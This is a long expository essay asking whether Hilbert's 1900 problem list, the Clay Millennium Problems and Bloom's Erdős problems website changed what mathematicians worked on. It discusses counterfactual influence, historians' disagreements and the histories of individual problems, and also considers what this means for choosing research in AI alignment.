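# Hilbert's problems and other famous problem lists: did they change what researchers worked on?

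## What it means for a problem list to have influence

A problem list is a published set of open questions that its author presents as deserving a field's attention. The most famous one in mathematics dates from 8 August 1900, when the German mathematician David Hilbert described ten unsolved problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris; the printed version of his lecture has 23. Mathematicians solved many of them over the following century, and the list has received much of the credit. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The millennium prize problems I*, Hilbert's problems "set the tone for much 20th century mathematical research". Whether the list deserves that credit depends on what mathematicians would have worked on if Hilbert had lectured on something else, which nobody could observe.

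Hilbert's list has had successors. In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* describes as classic problems "that have resisted solution". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often promising cash for solutions, but never collected them in one list. An English mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began to gather them on a website in 2023. According to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the site's database held 1,221 problems by 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have also written lists of open problems for their much younger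 field.

### Counterfactual influence

The counterfactual influence of a list is the difference between what happened after it appeared and what would have happened without it. A list may have no influence, or its influence can take several forms and vary from problem to problem.

A list labels a problem if researchers would have done the same work on it without the list. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's. The mathematician Trefethen (2026) writes in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* that number theorists' interest in it had been "enormous" ever since Riemann's paper. If they would have worked on it just as hard without the two lists, the lists labelled it.

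Acceleration means that a list brings forward a result others would have reached later. Hilbert's third problem, on the volumes of tetrahedra, is a possible example. Max Dehn published a solution very soon after Hilbert posed it, but according to Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run*, someone had already solved it without publishing. The answer was evidently within reach, so the list at most got it into print sooner.

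A list redirects research when it moves people to a question they would otherwise have left alone. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure and "forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them". Bloom runs the website, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the remark carries some weight because he makes it to play down those AI results.

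Framing, finally, is a change in how people put a question, which can change what counts as an answer or which tools they build. The Clay Institute's wording of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, helped to determine which theorem came first. It allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 relied on such a force. Critics called this a loophole, according to a Taiwanese news report by 陳威睿 (2026), *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, and two mathematicians have since announced a proof for the case without an outside force.

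A claim about a whole list can easily blur these cases. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* suggests that "in all likelihood" none of the AI companies' successes on Erdős problems would have happened without Bloom. That is believable for the forgotten problems, but much less so for the unit distance problem, a question about evenly spaced points in the plane, which OpenAI's model settled in May 2026. Erdős posed it in 1946, and by Adamczewski and Bloom's account it was famous and had been the subject of numerous papers. An AI company looking for a well-known conjecture could have found it without Bloom's website.

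The influence of a problem is also different from the influence of a list that includes it. Fermat's Last Theorem led the nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, which became central to number theory. Hilbert (1902) tells this story in *Mathematical Problems*, the English translation of his lecture, to show what a good problem can do, but he left Fermat's problem out of his 23. Mathematicians kept working on it anyway and had a proof by 1994. Anyone who argues that a Hilbert problem shaped a field has to show that listing it mattered, because Fermat's problem was influential without being listed.

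### Credit for acceleration

Suppose a problem list leads someone to prove a theorem in 1930 that would otherwise have been proved in 1940. The list deserves credit only for those ten years of having the theorem. They may be worth a great deal if other people build on the result at once, but they are worth very little if nobody uses it before 1950, even if the theorem is deep.

The same reasoning applies to individual researchers. The forum post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* argues that a discovery had little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards, and asks for discoveries that nobody else was near. Its first candidate is Claude Shannon's information theory, because the closest earlier work was some twenty years old. But when nobody else was near a discovery, it is hard to estimate how many years sooner it came than it otherwise would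 have. One reader of the post objects that such cases are hard to verify unless the world neglected the discovery for so long that others had to make it again, as happened with Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. It is similarly hard to estimate how many years a problem list gained. If a second person solves a problem independently, the dates put a rough limit on the gain, but otherwise the number is a guess.

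### Ripe problems

The most serious obstacle to crediting a list with the progress that follows it is that good lists tend to include problems on which progress was likely anyway. Hilbert said in his lecture that a problem should be "difficult in order to entice us, yet not completely inaccessible". A list-maker who follows this advice will tend to choose problems for which the needed tools and interested people already exist. Progress after publication is therefore what one would expect whether the list worked or it had no effect and its author was a good judge of where the field was going.

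A made-up case gives an idea of the size of the error. A topic produces 20 papers a year, and its output has been growing by 10% a year. Someone puts it on a list. Ten years later it produces 60 papers a year. A plain comparison of before and after credits the list with 40 papers a year. But a topic that simply carries on growing at 10% reaches

20 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 52

papers a year with no list at all. The list accounts for the remaining 8, a fifth of the naive figure. In terms of time, the topic would have got to 60 papers anyway, about a year and a half later.

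Even the 8 extra papers depend on having the growth rate right. If the topic would have grown at 8% without the list, it would have reached 43 papers, and the list would account for 17. At 12% it would have reached 62, and the list would appear to have done slight harm. Nobody is likely to know the underlying growth of a branch of mathematics in 1900 to within two percentage points. We also can't tell from this calculation where the extra papers came from. If mathematicians gave up equally good work elsewhere to write them, the list helped the topic without benefiting mathematics as a whole.

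How much ripeness distorts the picture depends on how the list's author chose the problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute picked questions that, according to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), "had defied all attempts to resolve" them over many years. This comes close to selecting against ripeness, so slow progress afterwards would not show that the list had failed. Bloom gathered as many Erdős problems as he could find, both easy and hard. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of those that AI systems later solved needed only "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". A list is probably most useful when, as with these problems, the techniques already exist but people aren't applying them.

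Hilbert thought it "difficult and often impossible" to judge a problem's value in advance, but this only partly answers the charge that he chose problems that were about to be solved. By value he meant what science would eventually gain from a problem, and a mathematician may be unable to foresee that and still have a fair idea of which problems will soon be solved.

Even convincing evidence that Hilbert changed what people worked on would not show how much of the change was due to his list. He was among the most respected mathematicians of his generation and worked at Göttingen, then the leading centre of the subject. "So, it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person," the historian Jeremy Gray says in the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026). Students and colleagues might have taken up many of the same questions from Hilbert's teaching even if he had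 never published them as a list, and the same 23 problems might have had no effect if an obscure author had published them.

### Survivorship bias

People ask about the influence of Hilbert's list because it is famous, partly for how much good mathematics followed it. Historians seldom study lists that led nowhere. Anyone who reasons from the lists that come to mind is therefore considering mostly successful ones, and will overestimate the influence of a typical list.

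Some of this filtering happens before a list exists. In 1954 the organisers of the International Congress in Amsterdam invited John von Neumann, a leading mathematician, to speak on unsolved problems as Hilbert had. Von Neumann said in his address, *Unsolved problems in mathematics*, that Hilbert's problems had proved "prototypical for much of the development that followed" and that it would be "absolutely foolish" to try to emulate them. A survey of the episode, also titled *Unsolved problems in mathematics* (2001), describes the address as unpublished. If comparison with Hilbert deters a mathematician of that rank, the lists that do appear are not a fair sample of those that people could have written.

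The bias also occurs within a single list. Accounts of Hilbert's influence focus on the problems that opened up new subjects. They give less space to the fourth, which some mathematicians consider too vague to have a solution, or the twenty-third, which is only a call for further development of the calculus of variations.

A fair test of the influence of problem lists would need to count all the lists in some field and period, including those that nobody now reads. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a close parallel in reports of AI successes on open problems. Companies announce what their systems solve but not what they fail to solve, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". To avoid this, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved 3% of the set and the other four solved nothing.

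### Why alignment researchers care

People who work on AI alignment often ask whether a piece of research would have happened without them. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* notes that several groups plan to hand much of alignment research to AI systems, and argues that this should lower the value placed on doing the research now. Others doubt that the alignment movement has made much difference so far. One commenter in *The AI people have been right a lot* thinks AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that outside academics already dominate several research areas that matter to alignment. These are forum opinions without measurements to support them. But if they are right, a list that names such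 areas mostly labels work that would happen anyway.

A few people can write a problem list in a matter of months. If it redirects even a small part of a field towards better questions, writing it may be among the least replaceable things a researcher can do, and the 8 extra papers a year in the made-up example would be well worth the effort. If lists only label problems that researchers would have worked on anyway, the same people should have spent those months on one of the problems. Getting results sooner may also matter more in AI safety than in number theory. A theorem about primes keeps most of its value if it arrives ten years late, but a method for checking what an AI system is trying to do may come too late for the systems it was meant to check.

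Problem lists may remain useful even if researchers delegate more work to AI. After Bloom put Erdős's scattered questions in one place, AI companies saw that they could use the collection as a benchmark, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked as open there. If machines do more of the solving, choosing and stating problems becomes a larger share of the work left to people. That holds only if the problems can be stated clearly enough for someone to check the answers, which is far easier in combinatorics than in AI alignment.

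### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statistical studies deal with ripeness most directly. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) compared prizewinning topics with others that had grown in the same way for the ten years before the prize. They found that the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers a decade after the prize, though they call their test non-causal. Counts of papers and authors can show redirection but will mostly miss framing, because a paper counts the same whether or not its question is a better one.

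Comparing lists can suggest why one caught on and another did not, but there are few famous lists, and they all differ at once in author, field and prize money. Cash prizes are hard to use as a test of incentives because the amounts are not random. Erdős offered more for problems he thought harder or more important, so a large prize going unclaimed for decades does not necessarily mean that money has no effect.

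Solvers may be the best source on whether a list led them to a problem. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and does mathematics in his spare time, worked on an Erdős problem with Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician. He told Quanta Magazine that the collaboration "would not have been possible without Tom's website". But he cannot know whether somebody else would have solved the problem a year later. Solvers' accounts also leave out the people who spent years on a listed problem without success.

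The history of a single problem can fill some of the gaps in the solver's memory by establishing who was working on the problem before the list appeared, which tools they had and whether a rival was close behind. This is often enough to tell whether the list sped up the work or only put a label on it. Judging a whole list this way takes many such histories. Historians who do judge whole lists work from letters, reviews and congress reports, and some of their conclusions are better supported than others. In *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, the historian Grattan-Guinness can document that the discussion after Hilbert's lecture was "desultory". His further claim that the later glamour of the problems "may have distorted priorities somewhat" can't be documented in the same way, because it depends on what mathematicians would have worked on if the list had not had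 that glamour.

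## What historians say about Hilbert's list

### How Hilbert wrote and published it

In the winter of 1899–1900, Hilbert received an invitation to speak at the congress in Paris. Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician, who was to preside, was glad to have him. In his letter, *4-40-1. H. Poincaré à David Hilbert*, he allowed Hilbert three-quarters of an hour and asked him to keep this to himself, since everyone else would want the same.

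Hilbert considered two subjects for his lecture. One was a reply to Poincaré's talk at the previous congress, in 1897, on the relations between pure analysis and mathematical physics, and the other was a collection of open problems. He asked his friend Hermann Minkowski, who answered on 5 January 1900 that with the problems "you could have people talking about your lecture decades later". According to *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (Thiele 2003), Hilbert was still undecided at the end of March, when he asked another friend, Adolf Hurwitz. Hilbert was teaching ten hours a week that summer and missed the deadline for the programme, which listed no lecture by him. In mid-July he surprised both friends with page proofs of the full article. Grattan-Guinness thinks it very likely that no referee had read it. Minkowski and Hurwitz advised him to shorten the lecture, and he cut it to ten problems.

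Because Hilbert was late, the organisers did not announce him as a main speaker. He spoke at a joint session of two sections, one on history and bibliography and the other on teaching. Charlotte Angas Scott, an English mathematician who worked in the United States, described the week for American readers in *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris* (1900). About 1,000 mathematicians had said they would come, but only about 250 did, and an average section meeting drew about 90 people. Scott called the discussion after Hilbert's talk "desultory", and the minutes, in MacTutor's *1900 ICM*, record only two comments. Giuseppe Peano said that a talk by his colleague Alessandro Padoa would deal with the second problem, on the axioms of arithmetic, and Rudolf Mehmke mentioned some of his own work on equations of the seventh degree. Two weeks later, Hilbert described the congress to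 Hurwitz without mentioning his own lecture.

The list reached most of its readers in print. The Göttingen Academy published the 23 problems in the autumn of 1900, a German journal reprinted them the next year with three additions, and complete French and English versions had appeared by 1902. Scott writes that Hilbert referred his listeners to an article that had yet to appear, and Léonce Laugel made the full French translation from a German text of 1901. Graves (2001), in a review of Jeremy Gray's book *The Hilbert Challenge*, can therefore hardly be right that the audience left the hall with all 23 problems in French. The reviewer for the *Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik*, the reviewing journal of the time, copied out the problems' titles but accidentally skipped three.

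Some people saw the importance of the problems almost immediately. The American mathematician George Bruce Halsted called Hilbert's paper "epoch-making for the history of mathematics" in September 1900, and the editors of the congress proceedings printed it with the main lectures although it had not been one. These judgements can't be hindsight, because hardly anyone had solved any of the problems yet. The list's early reputation must have come from the text and its author's name. This praise doesn't show that mathematicians worked on the problems.

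### Gray's case for a real effect

Gray believes that many people did work on Hilbert's problems. The problems, Gray writes, "very quickly succeeded in getting young mathematicians to create the future" that Hilbert had imagined, though not always accurately. One of them, Sergei Bernstein, travelled from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present a proof for the nineteenth problem. The problem concerns elliptic partial differential equations, a class that includes the equations for steady temperatures and electric potentials. Physicists expected such equations to have very well-behaved solutions, but mathematicians had known since the 1870s that some do not. Hilbert proposed conditions under which the solutions should be well behaved, and Bernstein proved him right. Gray credits the nineteenth problem with reopening the whole subject of partial differential equations, and traces much of the later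 theory to the work it inspired.

This is good evidence that the list influenced at least Bernstein's work. He proved the statement in the form Hilbert had given it and brought the proof to Hilbert's university, so he was clearly answering Hilbert's question. The wording of the problem also mattered, because it replaced a false general expectation with a specific claim that someone could prove. We can't tell from this episode how much longer the theorem would have taken without the list.

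Gray's other main example is algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. He writes that its great development "was surely animated by Hilbert's problems". The Japanese mathematician Teiji Takagi, who had studied under Hilbert in Göttingen in 1900, obtained a crucial generalisation in 1920. Emil Artin came across Takagi's work "almost by accident" in 1923, and his work on it allowed Helmut Hasse to solve the ninth problem in 1927.

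The list's influence is harder to see here. Takagi had learned from Hilbert in person, and Artin found Takagi's work by luck. Hilbert had also published a long report on the subject, the *Zahlbericht*, three years before the Paris lecture. The biographical entry *David Hilbert* (2008) calls it "the bible of all who learned algebraic number theory" for half a century and says that it laid the groundwork for the theory that Takagi, Artin and Hasse later built. Someone who took up these questions in 1920 could have got them from the *Zahlbericht* without reading the Paris lecture. The work on differential equations is better evidence of the list's influence, since Hilbert's main publications in analysis came after 1900 and no earlier book of his could have supplied the questions.

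Gray also explains why Hilbert's problems caught on when other people's did not. For Hilbert, he writes, solving problems and building theories "went hand in hand". Hilbert told his readers why each problem mattered and what theory it belonged to, and some entries, such as the call to base physics on axioms, are whole research programmes. Several are also vague. Gray told the Simons Foundation that if he were "Hilbert's lawyer", he would say they are vague for a purpose, because a loose question leaves readers room to interpret it. Historians' accounts of Hilbert's correspondence with Minkowski and Hurwitz show no sign that he planned this, but a vague problem can be useful even if its author didn't intend the vagueness. The programme of the 2026 International Congress included a lecture on the physics problem, 126 years after Hilbert posed it.

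Gray credits the problems' reputation partly to the text, but also to the prestige of Hilbert and Göttingen and to Bourbaki, which revived that reputation after 1945. Bourbaki was the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from axioms. Logicians, applied mathematicians and algebraists could all claim to be Hilbert's heirs, and Bourbaki made the claim for number theory and algebra. In 1947 André Weil, one of its founders, quoted Hilbert on the importance of problems and singled out three from the list, all close to Weil's own interests. Gray says these writers' Hilbert was "created in their own image". The problems gained prestige as Bourbaki's influence grew, and those still unsolved gained more because they had been open for so long.

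Part of the list's fame therefore dates from half a century after the lecture and comes from people who had their own reasons to invoke it. But not all of it came from Bourbaki. In 1930 Ludwig Bieberbach, a professor in Berlin, wrote an analysis of the influence of the 23 problems, which Graves says Gray discusses in his book. The existence of such an analysis shows that people were crediting the list with influence well before the war. Bieberbach was not a neutral judge of how much credit it deserved. He had solved part of the eighteenth problem in 1908, and Gray says he was drawn to the list by the fame it could bring him. He was still working on the problems when he wrote the analysis, and his *Bemerkungen zum dreizehnten Hilbertschen Problem* (1931) deals with the thirteenth.

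The same caution applies to Hermann Weyl, whom Thiele quotes as saying that mathematicians "often measured our progress" by checking which of Hilbert's questions had been settled. Weyl was Hilbert's best student, and his remark is about measuring progress rather than choosing research topics. A mathematician can follow the 23 problems with great interest while spending a whole career on something else.

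### Grattan-Guinness's doubts

Grattan-Guinness compared the list with the mathematics of 1900 rather than with later work, and found it much less impressive as a survey. Hilbert left out numerical mathematics almost entirely, although it is full of problems in the ordinary sense of the word. He largely missed the work of the Italian geometers, apparently because he had trouble reading Italian, which may also be why he did nothing about Peano's objection when he revised the text. In the fourteenth problem he forgot to cite a recent paper by Hurwitz, one of the two friends who had read the proofs of his text, and had to apologise. He gave the calculus of variations more than its share, which Grattan-Guinness attributed to Hilbert's recent interest in it.

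Applied mathematics is the area Hilbert's list covers worst. Hilbert said in his introduction that the oldest problems in every branch of mathematics come from experience, but only the sixth problem is explicitly about applications. Most of its references are to mechanics, and none are to electromagnetism, which had been a major field of mathematical research for decades. Hilbert must have known about the field, because in 1899 his Göttingen colleague Emil Wiechert had written a survey of it for the same celebration for which Hilbert wrote his *Foundations of Geometry*, and many surviving copies have the two works bound together. Hilbert's introduction also gives the three-body problem, on how three masses move under each other's gravity, as an example of a great problem, but it isn't on the list. Grattan-Guinness asks whether there are really 25 problems, counting this one and Fermat's.

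The list may also contain fewer than 23 problems. The twenty-third calls for developing the calculus of variations, and Grattan-Guinness says one could ask the same for any branch of mathematics. He has similar doubts about the second, sixth and fifteenth. Thiele counts eight entries that read more like research programmes, and says that 12 of the other 15 had been completely solved by 2003. The share of Hilbert's problems that mathematicians have solved therefore depends on how one treats these eight.

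Thiele is more forgiving about the rest, because he thinks the lack of time explains many of the faults. He also points out that Hilbert himself called the problems "merely samples". Hilbert had been writing down problems and remarks in notebooks since 1885, and Thiele was surprised at how little Hilbert used them for the lecture. The list was therefore closer to a record of what happened to be on Hilbert's mind in the first half of 1900 than to a summary of his notebooks.

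Hilbert's notebooks contain a twenty-fourth problem that he dropped from the list. It asked for criteria of simplicity for proofs, and for a way to show that a given proof is the simplest possible. Hilbert never published it, and Thiele, who printed it a century later, knew of no response to it except Hilbert's own. It is a rare example of a Hilbert problem that did not make the list, but a poor comparison with those that did, because nobody could respond to a problem in an unpublished notebook. A problem he had published somewhere less prominent would be a better comparison. Hilbert may also have dropped this one because it was too vague to attract anyone.

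### Whose problems were they?

Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, admiringly called him "the man of problems" in 1922, as quoted in *Hilbert's wide program* (2017). But in a later biography, Blumenthal wrote that "quite few" of the problems on Hilbert's list came from the general state of mathematics or from what other researchers were doing. Grattan-Guinness uses this remark as evidence of how personal the list was.

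If Blumenthal was right that few people besides Hilbert were asking these questions, then mathematicians elsewhere who took them up had probably moved from other work, which supports the case that the list influenced them. It weakens the case for the list's influence in Göttingen, where people could have got the questions from Hilbert himself.

Blumenthal's remark is too strong, however, because Hilbert borrowed several of the problems. The first came from Georg Cantor's set theory, the fifth from Sophus Lie's theory of continuous groups, the eighth from Bernhard Riemann and the twelfth from Leopold Kronecker. The twenty-second began with a theorem that Poincaré had published in 1883 and that, according to Scott's report of the lecture, was "subject to some limitations". Poincaré removed the main limitations himself in 1907, at about the same time as the German mathematician Paul Koebe. Hilbert's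 list can hardly have directed Poincaré to his own theorem. The borrowed problems include several of the best known, and they are the ones where the list is most likely to have labelled existing research rather than redirected it. Better evidence of redirection would come from the problems that were Hilbert's own, and from people who took them up far from Göttingen.

### What the list left out

Several subjects that became central to twentieth-century mathematics are missing from the list or barely on it, though historians do not quite agree on which. Grattan-Guinness counts topology, the study of properties of shapes that stretching and bending do not change, among the branches that Hilbert covered or at least illustrated. According to Graves, Gray finds very little topology on the list. The difference depends on how much weight one gives the sixteenth problem, which is partly about how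 the separate pieces of a curve can be positioned relative to each other.

Grattan-Guinness defends Hilbert on three other omissions: matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic. Their basic ideas existed in 1900, but few mathematicians thought of these fields as separate branches of mathematics. He checked this against a vast German encyclopedia of mathematics, begun in the 1890s under Felix Klein, Hilbert's senior colleague in Göttingen. It had no articles specifically on matrix theory or mathematical logic, and only a few on particular topics in statistics. All three fields grew quickly from the 1920s on and later helped mathematicians solve several of Hilbert's problems. Logic is a special case because Hilbert's second problem, on whether the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, gave it one of its main questions.

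Functional analysis is the most instructive omission. It treats functions as points in a space, and it grew partly out of the study of integral equations, in which the unknown is a function under an integral sign. The Swedish mathematician Ivar Fredholm found a way to solve an important class of these equations. According to MacTutor, the minutes for 7 August 1900, the day before Hilbert's lecture, list a paper by Fredholm on inverting definite integrals in the mechanics section. Hilbert's list contains nothing on the subject, but he published a series of papers on integral equations between 1904 and 1910. *David Hilbert* ranks them as his most important contribution to analysis. They introduced what mathematicians now call Hilbert space, and physicists later used the theory to explain the spectra of light.

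His students followed him there. Gray writes that most of them did not work on the 23 problems, and that in the early 1900s they were often drawn to Hilbert space instead. Graves mentions Hilbert's "restraint" in suggesting the problems to them. This is strong evidence that Hilbert's current work influenced the people near him more than his 1900 list did. It is weaker evidence about mathematicians elsewhere, who could read the lecture but could not attend his seminar. Hilbert may still have been interested in the list. Some of the problems were far too hard for a doctoral student, and a considerate supervisor would have kept them back.

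Grattan-Guinness suspected that the list distorted mathematicians' priorities. If it had drawn many people away from unlisted subjects, those subjects would probably have suffered, but functional analysis, statistics and topology all flourished. They might have flourished sooner without the list, though nobody has shown evidence of that. Applied mathematics is a more likely case of distortion, because the list neglected it and pure mathematicians did become dominant after 1945. But Bourbaki's own writing and teaching explain that shift more directly, and the list at most gave Bourbaki something to quote.

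### Poincaré's alternative

Poincaré was the one mathematician of the time whose authority matched Hilbert's, and historians have found no comment by him on the list. Grattan-Guinness suggests that he stayed silent because he wanted intuition and applications, while Hilbert offered axioms. Another possibility is that Poincaré didn't hear the lecture, since Hilbert told Hurwitz that Poincaré was at the congress only out of duty. Walter (2018) also notes that the two men seldom came into close personal contact. Poincaré praised Hilbert's work on the foundations of geometry at length, so he had no general objection to reading Hilbert or to axioms.

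The address Poincaré wrote for the Rome congress of 1908 supports Grattan-Guinness's reading of him rather better than his silence does. It had nearly the same title as Hilbert's, and Gaston Darboux read it out because Poincaré was ill. Poincaré began *The Future of Mathematics* (1908) by saying that the way to foresee the future of mathematics is to study its history and present condition. He went through ten areas, describing where each stood and in what general direction it might go, but did not list problems to solve. He found some value in the study of postulates and unusual geometries, but wanted to send "the main corps of our army" in the opposite direction, towards nature.

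Davis and Mumford (2008), in *Henri's Crystal Ball*, checked Poincaré's address against the century that followed. They think he did well in number theory, where he expected the study of equations in whole numbers to draw closer to the geometry of curves. In their view, this foreshadowed work that Weil began and others completed decades later. They admit that they had to read him generously, since much of what he wrote is vague, and they think Hilbert's *Zahlbericht* contained clearer leads. They say his address attracted far less attention than Hilbert's, apparently because he did not name specific problems, though they may not have meant to claim that one caused the other.

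Comparing Hilbert's address with Poincaré's comes close to an experiment, because two leading mathematicians addressed the same congress on the same subject eight years apart, and only Hilbert gave a numbered list. Hilbert's list became famous, while Poincaré's essay did not. This is some evidence that the format contributed to the list's fame, although Hilbert also had a large school in Göttingen and many students to spread his name, and Poincaré did not. Number theory developed roughly as Poincaré expected, but hardly anyone thinks his address caused this. The fact that mathematics also developed in the directions Hilbert proposed is therefore weak evidence that he influenced its course.

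### Where the historians disagree

Gray and Grattan-Guinness differ less over the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both describe a list that one man chose according to his own interests, with uneven coverage and some entries that are not really problems. Grattan-Guinness counts these as faults because he asks how well the list represented the mathematics of 1900, while Gray treats some of them as advantages because he asks what people did with it afterwards. Gray's approach is the more common one. According to the abstract of *Historical Events in the Background of Hilbert's Seventh Paris Problem* (2015), writers have usually looked forward from 1900, sometimes using the solutions to mark the progress of mathematics. An account that runs from each problem to its solution makes the list look like the start of the work, even where the work had begun long before.

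Grattan-Guinness, the best-known sceptic, doesn't contradict Gray on the main point. His complaint is about priorities, and a list can only distort a field's priorities if people follow it. He allows that Hilbert's list may have changed what mathematicians worked on, rather than merely labelling work already under way, but doubts that the change was for the better.

Archives could settle some of the remaining questions. Letters and drafts might show, for example, whether Bernstein was already working on elliptic equations when he first read Hilbert's nineteenth problem. Evidence that rivals were working on the same ideas would also help. According to *David Hilbert*, hardly one result in Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* would have stayed undiscovered if he had not written the book. We can have some confidence in this claim because Moritz Pasch and several Italians had already published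 many of the same ideas. There is no comparable evidence for the list as a whole. The most useful documents would be letters from mathematicians who read the 23 problems, considered changing direction and decided not to, but people rarely write to each other about such decisions.

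## What happened to individual Hilbert problems

Historians can often establish who was working on a particular problem in 1900 and who took it up later, and occasionally why. The people working on it in 1900 are easier to identify because Hilbert usually named those who had already made progress.

### The third and eighth problems

The third problem is about cutting solids into pieces. Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other polygon of the same area, but nobody knew how to do the same for solids of equal volume. Since Euclid, the proof that two pyramids with equal bases and heights have equal volumes had needed a limiting process, and Carl Friedrich Gauss complained about this in two letters. Hilbert suspected that cutting was not enough, and asked for two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular bases) of equal base and height that could not be cut into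 matching pieces.

Hilbert's student Dehn found such a pair in 1900. His idea was to attach a number to each solid that stays the same however one cuts up the solid and reassembles it. Halas (2020), in *Třetí Hilbertův problém*, gives the modern form of this number. For each edge, one multiplies the length ℓ by f(θ), where θ is the angle between the two faces that meet there, and then adds up the results:

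D = Σ ℓ f(θ)

The function f must satisfy f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(π) = 0. A cut across an edge divides its length, and a cut along an edge divides its angle, so neither changes D. The angles at each new edge made by a cut add up to π or 2π, so they contribute nothing. A cube has D = 0 because its angles are all π/2 and f(π/2) is half of f(π), which is 0. Dehn's two tetrahedra have different values of D, so cutting up and reassembling one cannot produce the other.

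Dehn cannot have found the third problem in the printed list, because his paper appeared in the same issue of the Göttingen journal as the 23 problems, according to Halas. Halas adds that it was not among the ten problems Hilbert presented in Paris. Dehn could still have got the question from Hilbert in person. MacTutor notes that Hilbert's work on the axioms of geometry had already stimulated Dehn's dissertation.

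Other people had also been close. In 1896 Raoul Bricard published the condition on which Dehn's argument depends. In 1882 the Academy of Arts and Sciences in Kraków had offered 500 francs for an answer to essentially the same question, and Ludwik Birkenmajer, a teacher at an agricultural school, sent in a correct 40-page solution. The judges thought it deserved the prize, but he never published it, so Hilbert could not have known about it. The problem was clearly ready to be solved by 1900, and Hilbert's list did little more than give it a name.

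The list also did little for the Riemann hypothesis, the main part of the eighth problem. The hypothesis was already famous, and it stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026. Hilbert named three mathematicians who had recently made essential progress on the distribution of primes. He also asked mathematicians to extend the results on primes to other number systems, a problem he thought "of no less interest and perhaps of still wider range". If his list changed anything in this subject, it was more likely through that suggestion.

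### The seventh problem

A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 does, and transcendental if it does not. The seventh problem is to prove that a^b is transcendental whenever a is algebraic (other than 0 and 1) and b is both algebraic and irrational. Hilbert's examples were 2^√2 and e^π. Charles Hermite and Ferdinand Lindemann had proved theorems about the exponential function, and Hurwitz had extended them, but Hilbert expected a proof for the seventh problem to be very difficult and to need entirely new methods.

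By 1920 Hilbert was even more pessimistic. Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* reproduces an account of a lecture Hilbert gave that year. He said he was hopeful that he would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people present might live to see one of Fermat's Last Theorem. But he said nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental.

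Mathematicians solved the three problems in the opposite order. In 1929 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Gelfond proved that e^π is transcendental, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gel'fond-Schneider method*. Carl Siegel, a number theorist in Frankfurt, used Gelfond's ideas to prove the same of 2^√2 and wrote to Hilbert to remind him of the lecture. Hilbert was a poor judge of which problems were close to being solved, even in number theory, which he knew as well as anyone, and this weakens the suspicion that he filled his list with problems he knew were ready to be solved.

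Gelfond and a German student, Theodor Schneider, proved the general theorem independently in 1934. Gelfond knew the problem was Hilbert's, since the title of his paper names the seventh problem. Schneider learned this only after solving it. According to MacTutor's *Theodor Schneider*, he took Siegel's course on transcendental numbers and chose an open question that Siegel had mentioned without attributing it to Hilbert. After a few months he handed in six pages, and Siegel told him that he had solved Hilbert's seventh problem.

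Schneider could truthfully have said that the list had nothing to do with his choice, but Siegel knew that the question came from Hilbert's list and may have included it in his course for that reason. A list can therefore influence people who do not know they are working on one of its problems, and they won't mention that influence in their accounts. The list can't have sped up the last step by much, since two people took it in the same year, soon after the partial results. It may have done more during the preceding three decades by keeping mathematicians aware of the question.

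### The nineteenth, fifth and sixth problems

The nineteenth problem, which Bernstein solved in 1904, asks when the solutions of a differential equation must be analytic, which means that near every point a power series describes them exactly. Émile Picard had studied certain linear equations of this kind by 1890, and people knew a few other examples. Hilbert noticed that most of the examples came from problems of making an integral as small as possible. If F is the quantity under the integral sign, and p and q are the slopes of the unknown surface in two directions, his main condition was

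(∂²F/∂p²)(∂²F/∂q²) − (∂²F/∂p∂q)² > 0.

Hilbert asked whether all solutions are analytic whenever this condition holds and F itself is analytic, even if the prescribed boundary values are merely continuous. He framed the problem by turning a handful of separate equations into a class with a simple test for membership, and Bernstein proved the theorem for that class. Gray writes that describing the results that followed in the field would take more than one book. Bernstein came from Paris, where Picard taught, so he might have worked on something similar without Hilbert, but perhaps not in such generality.

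Hilbert's fifth problem concerned Lie's theory of continuous groups of transformations, such as the rotations of space. Lie had assumed that the functions describing these groups are differentiable. Friedrich Schur had already managed with a weaker assumption for some of the groups, and Hilbert asked how much of the theory remains true without any such assumption. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin settled the main question in 1952 by showing that the assumption is unnecessary.

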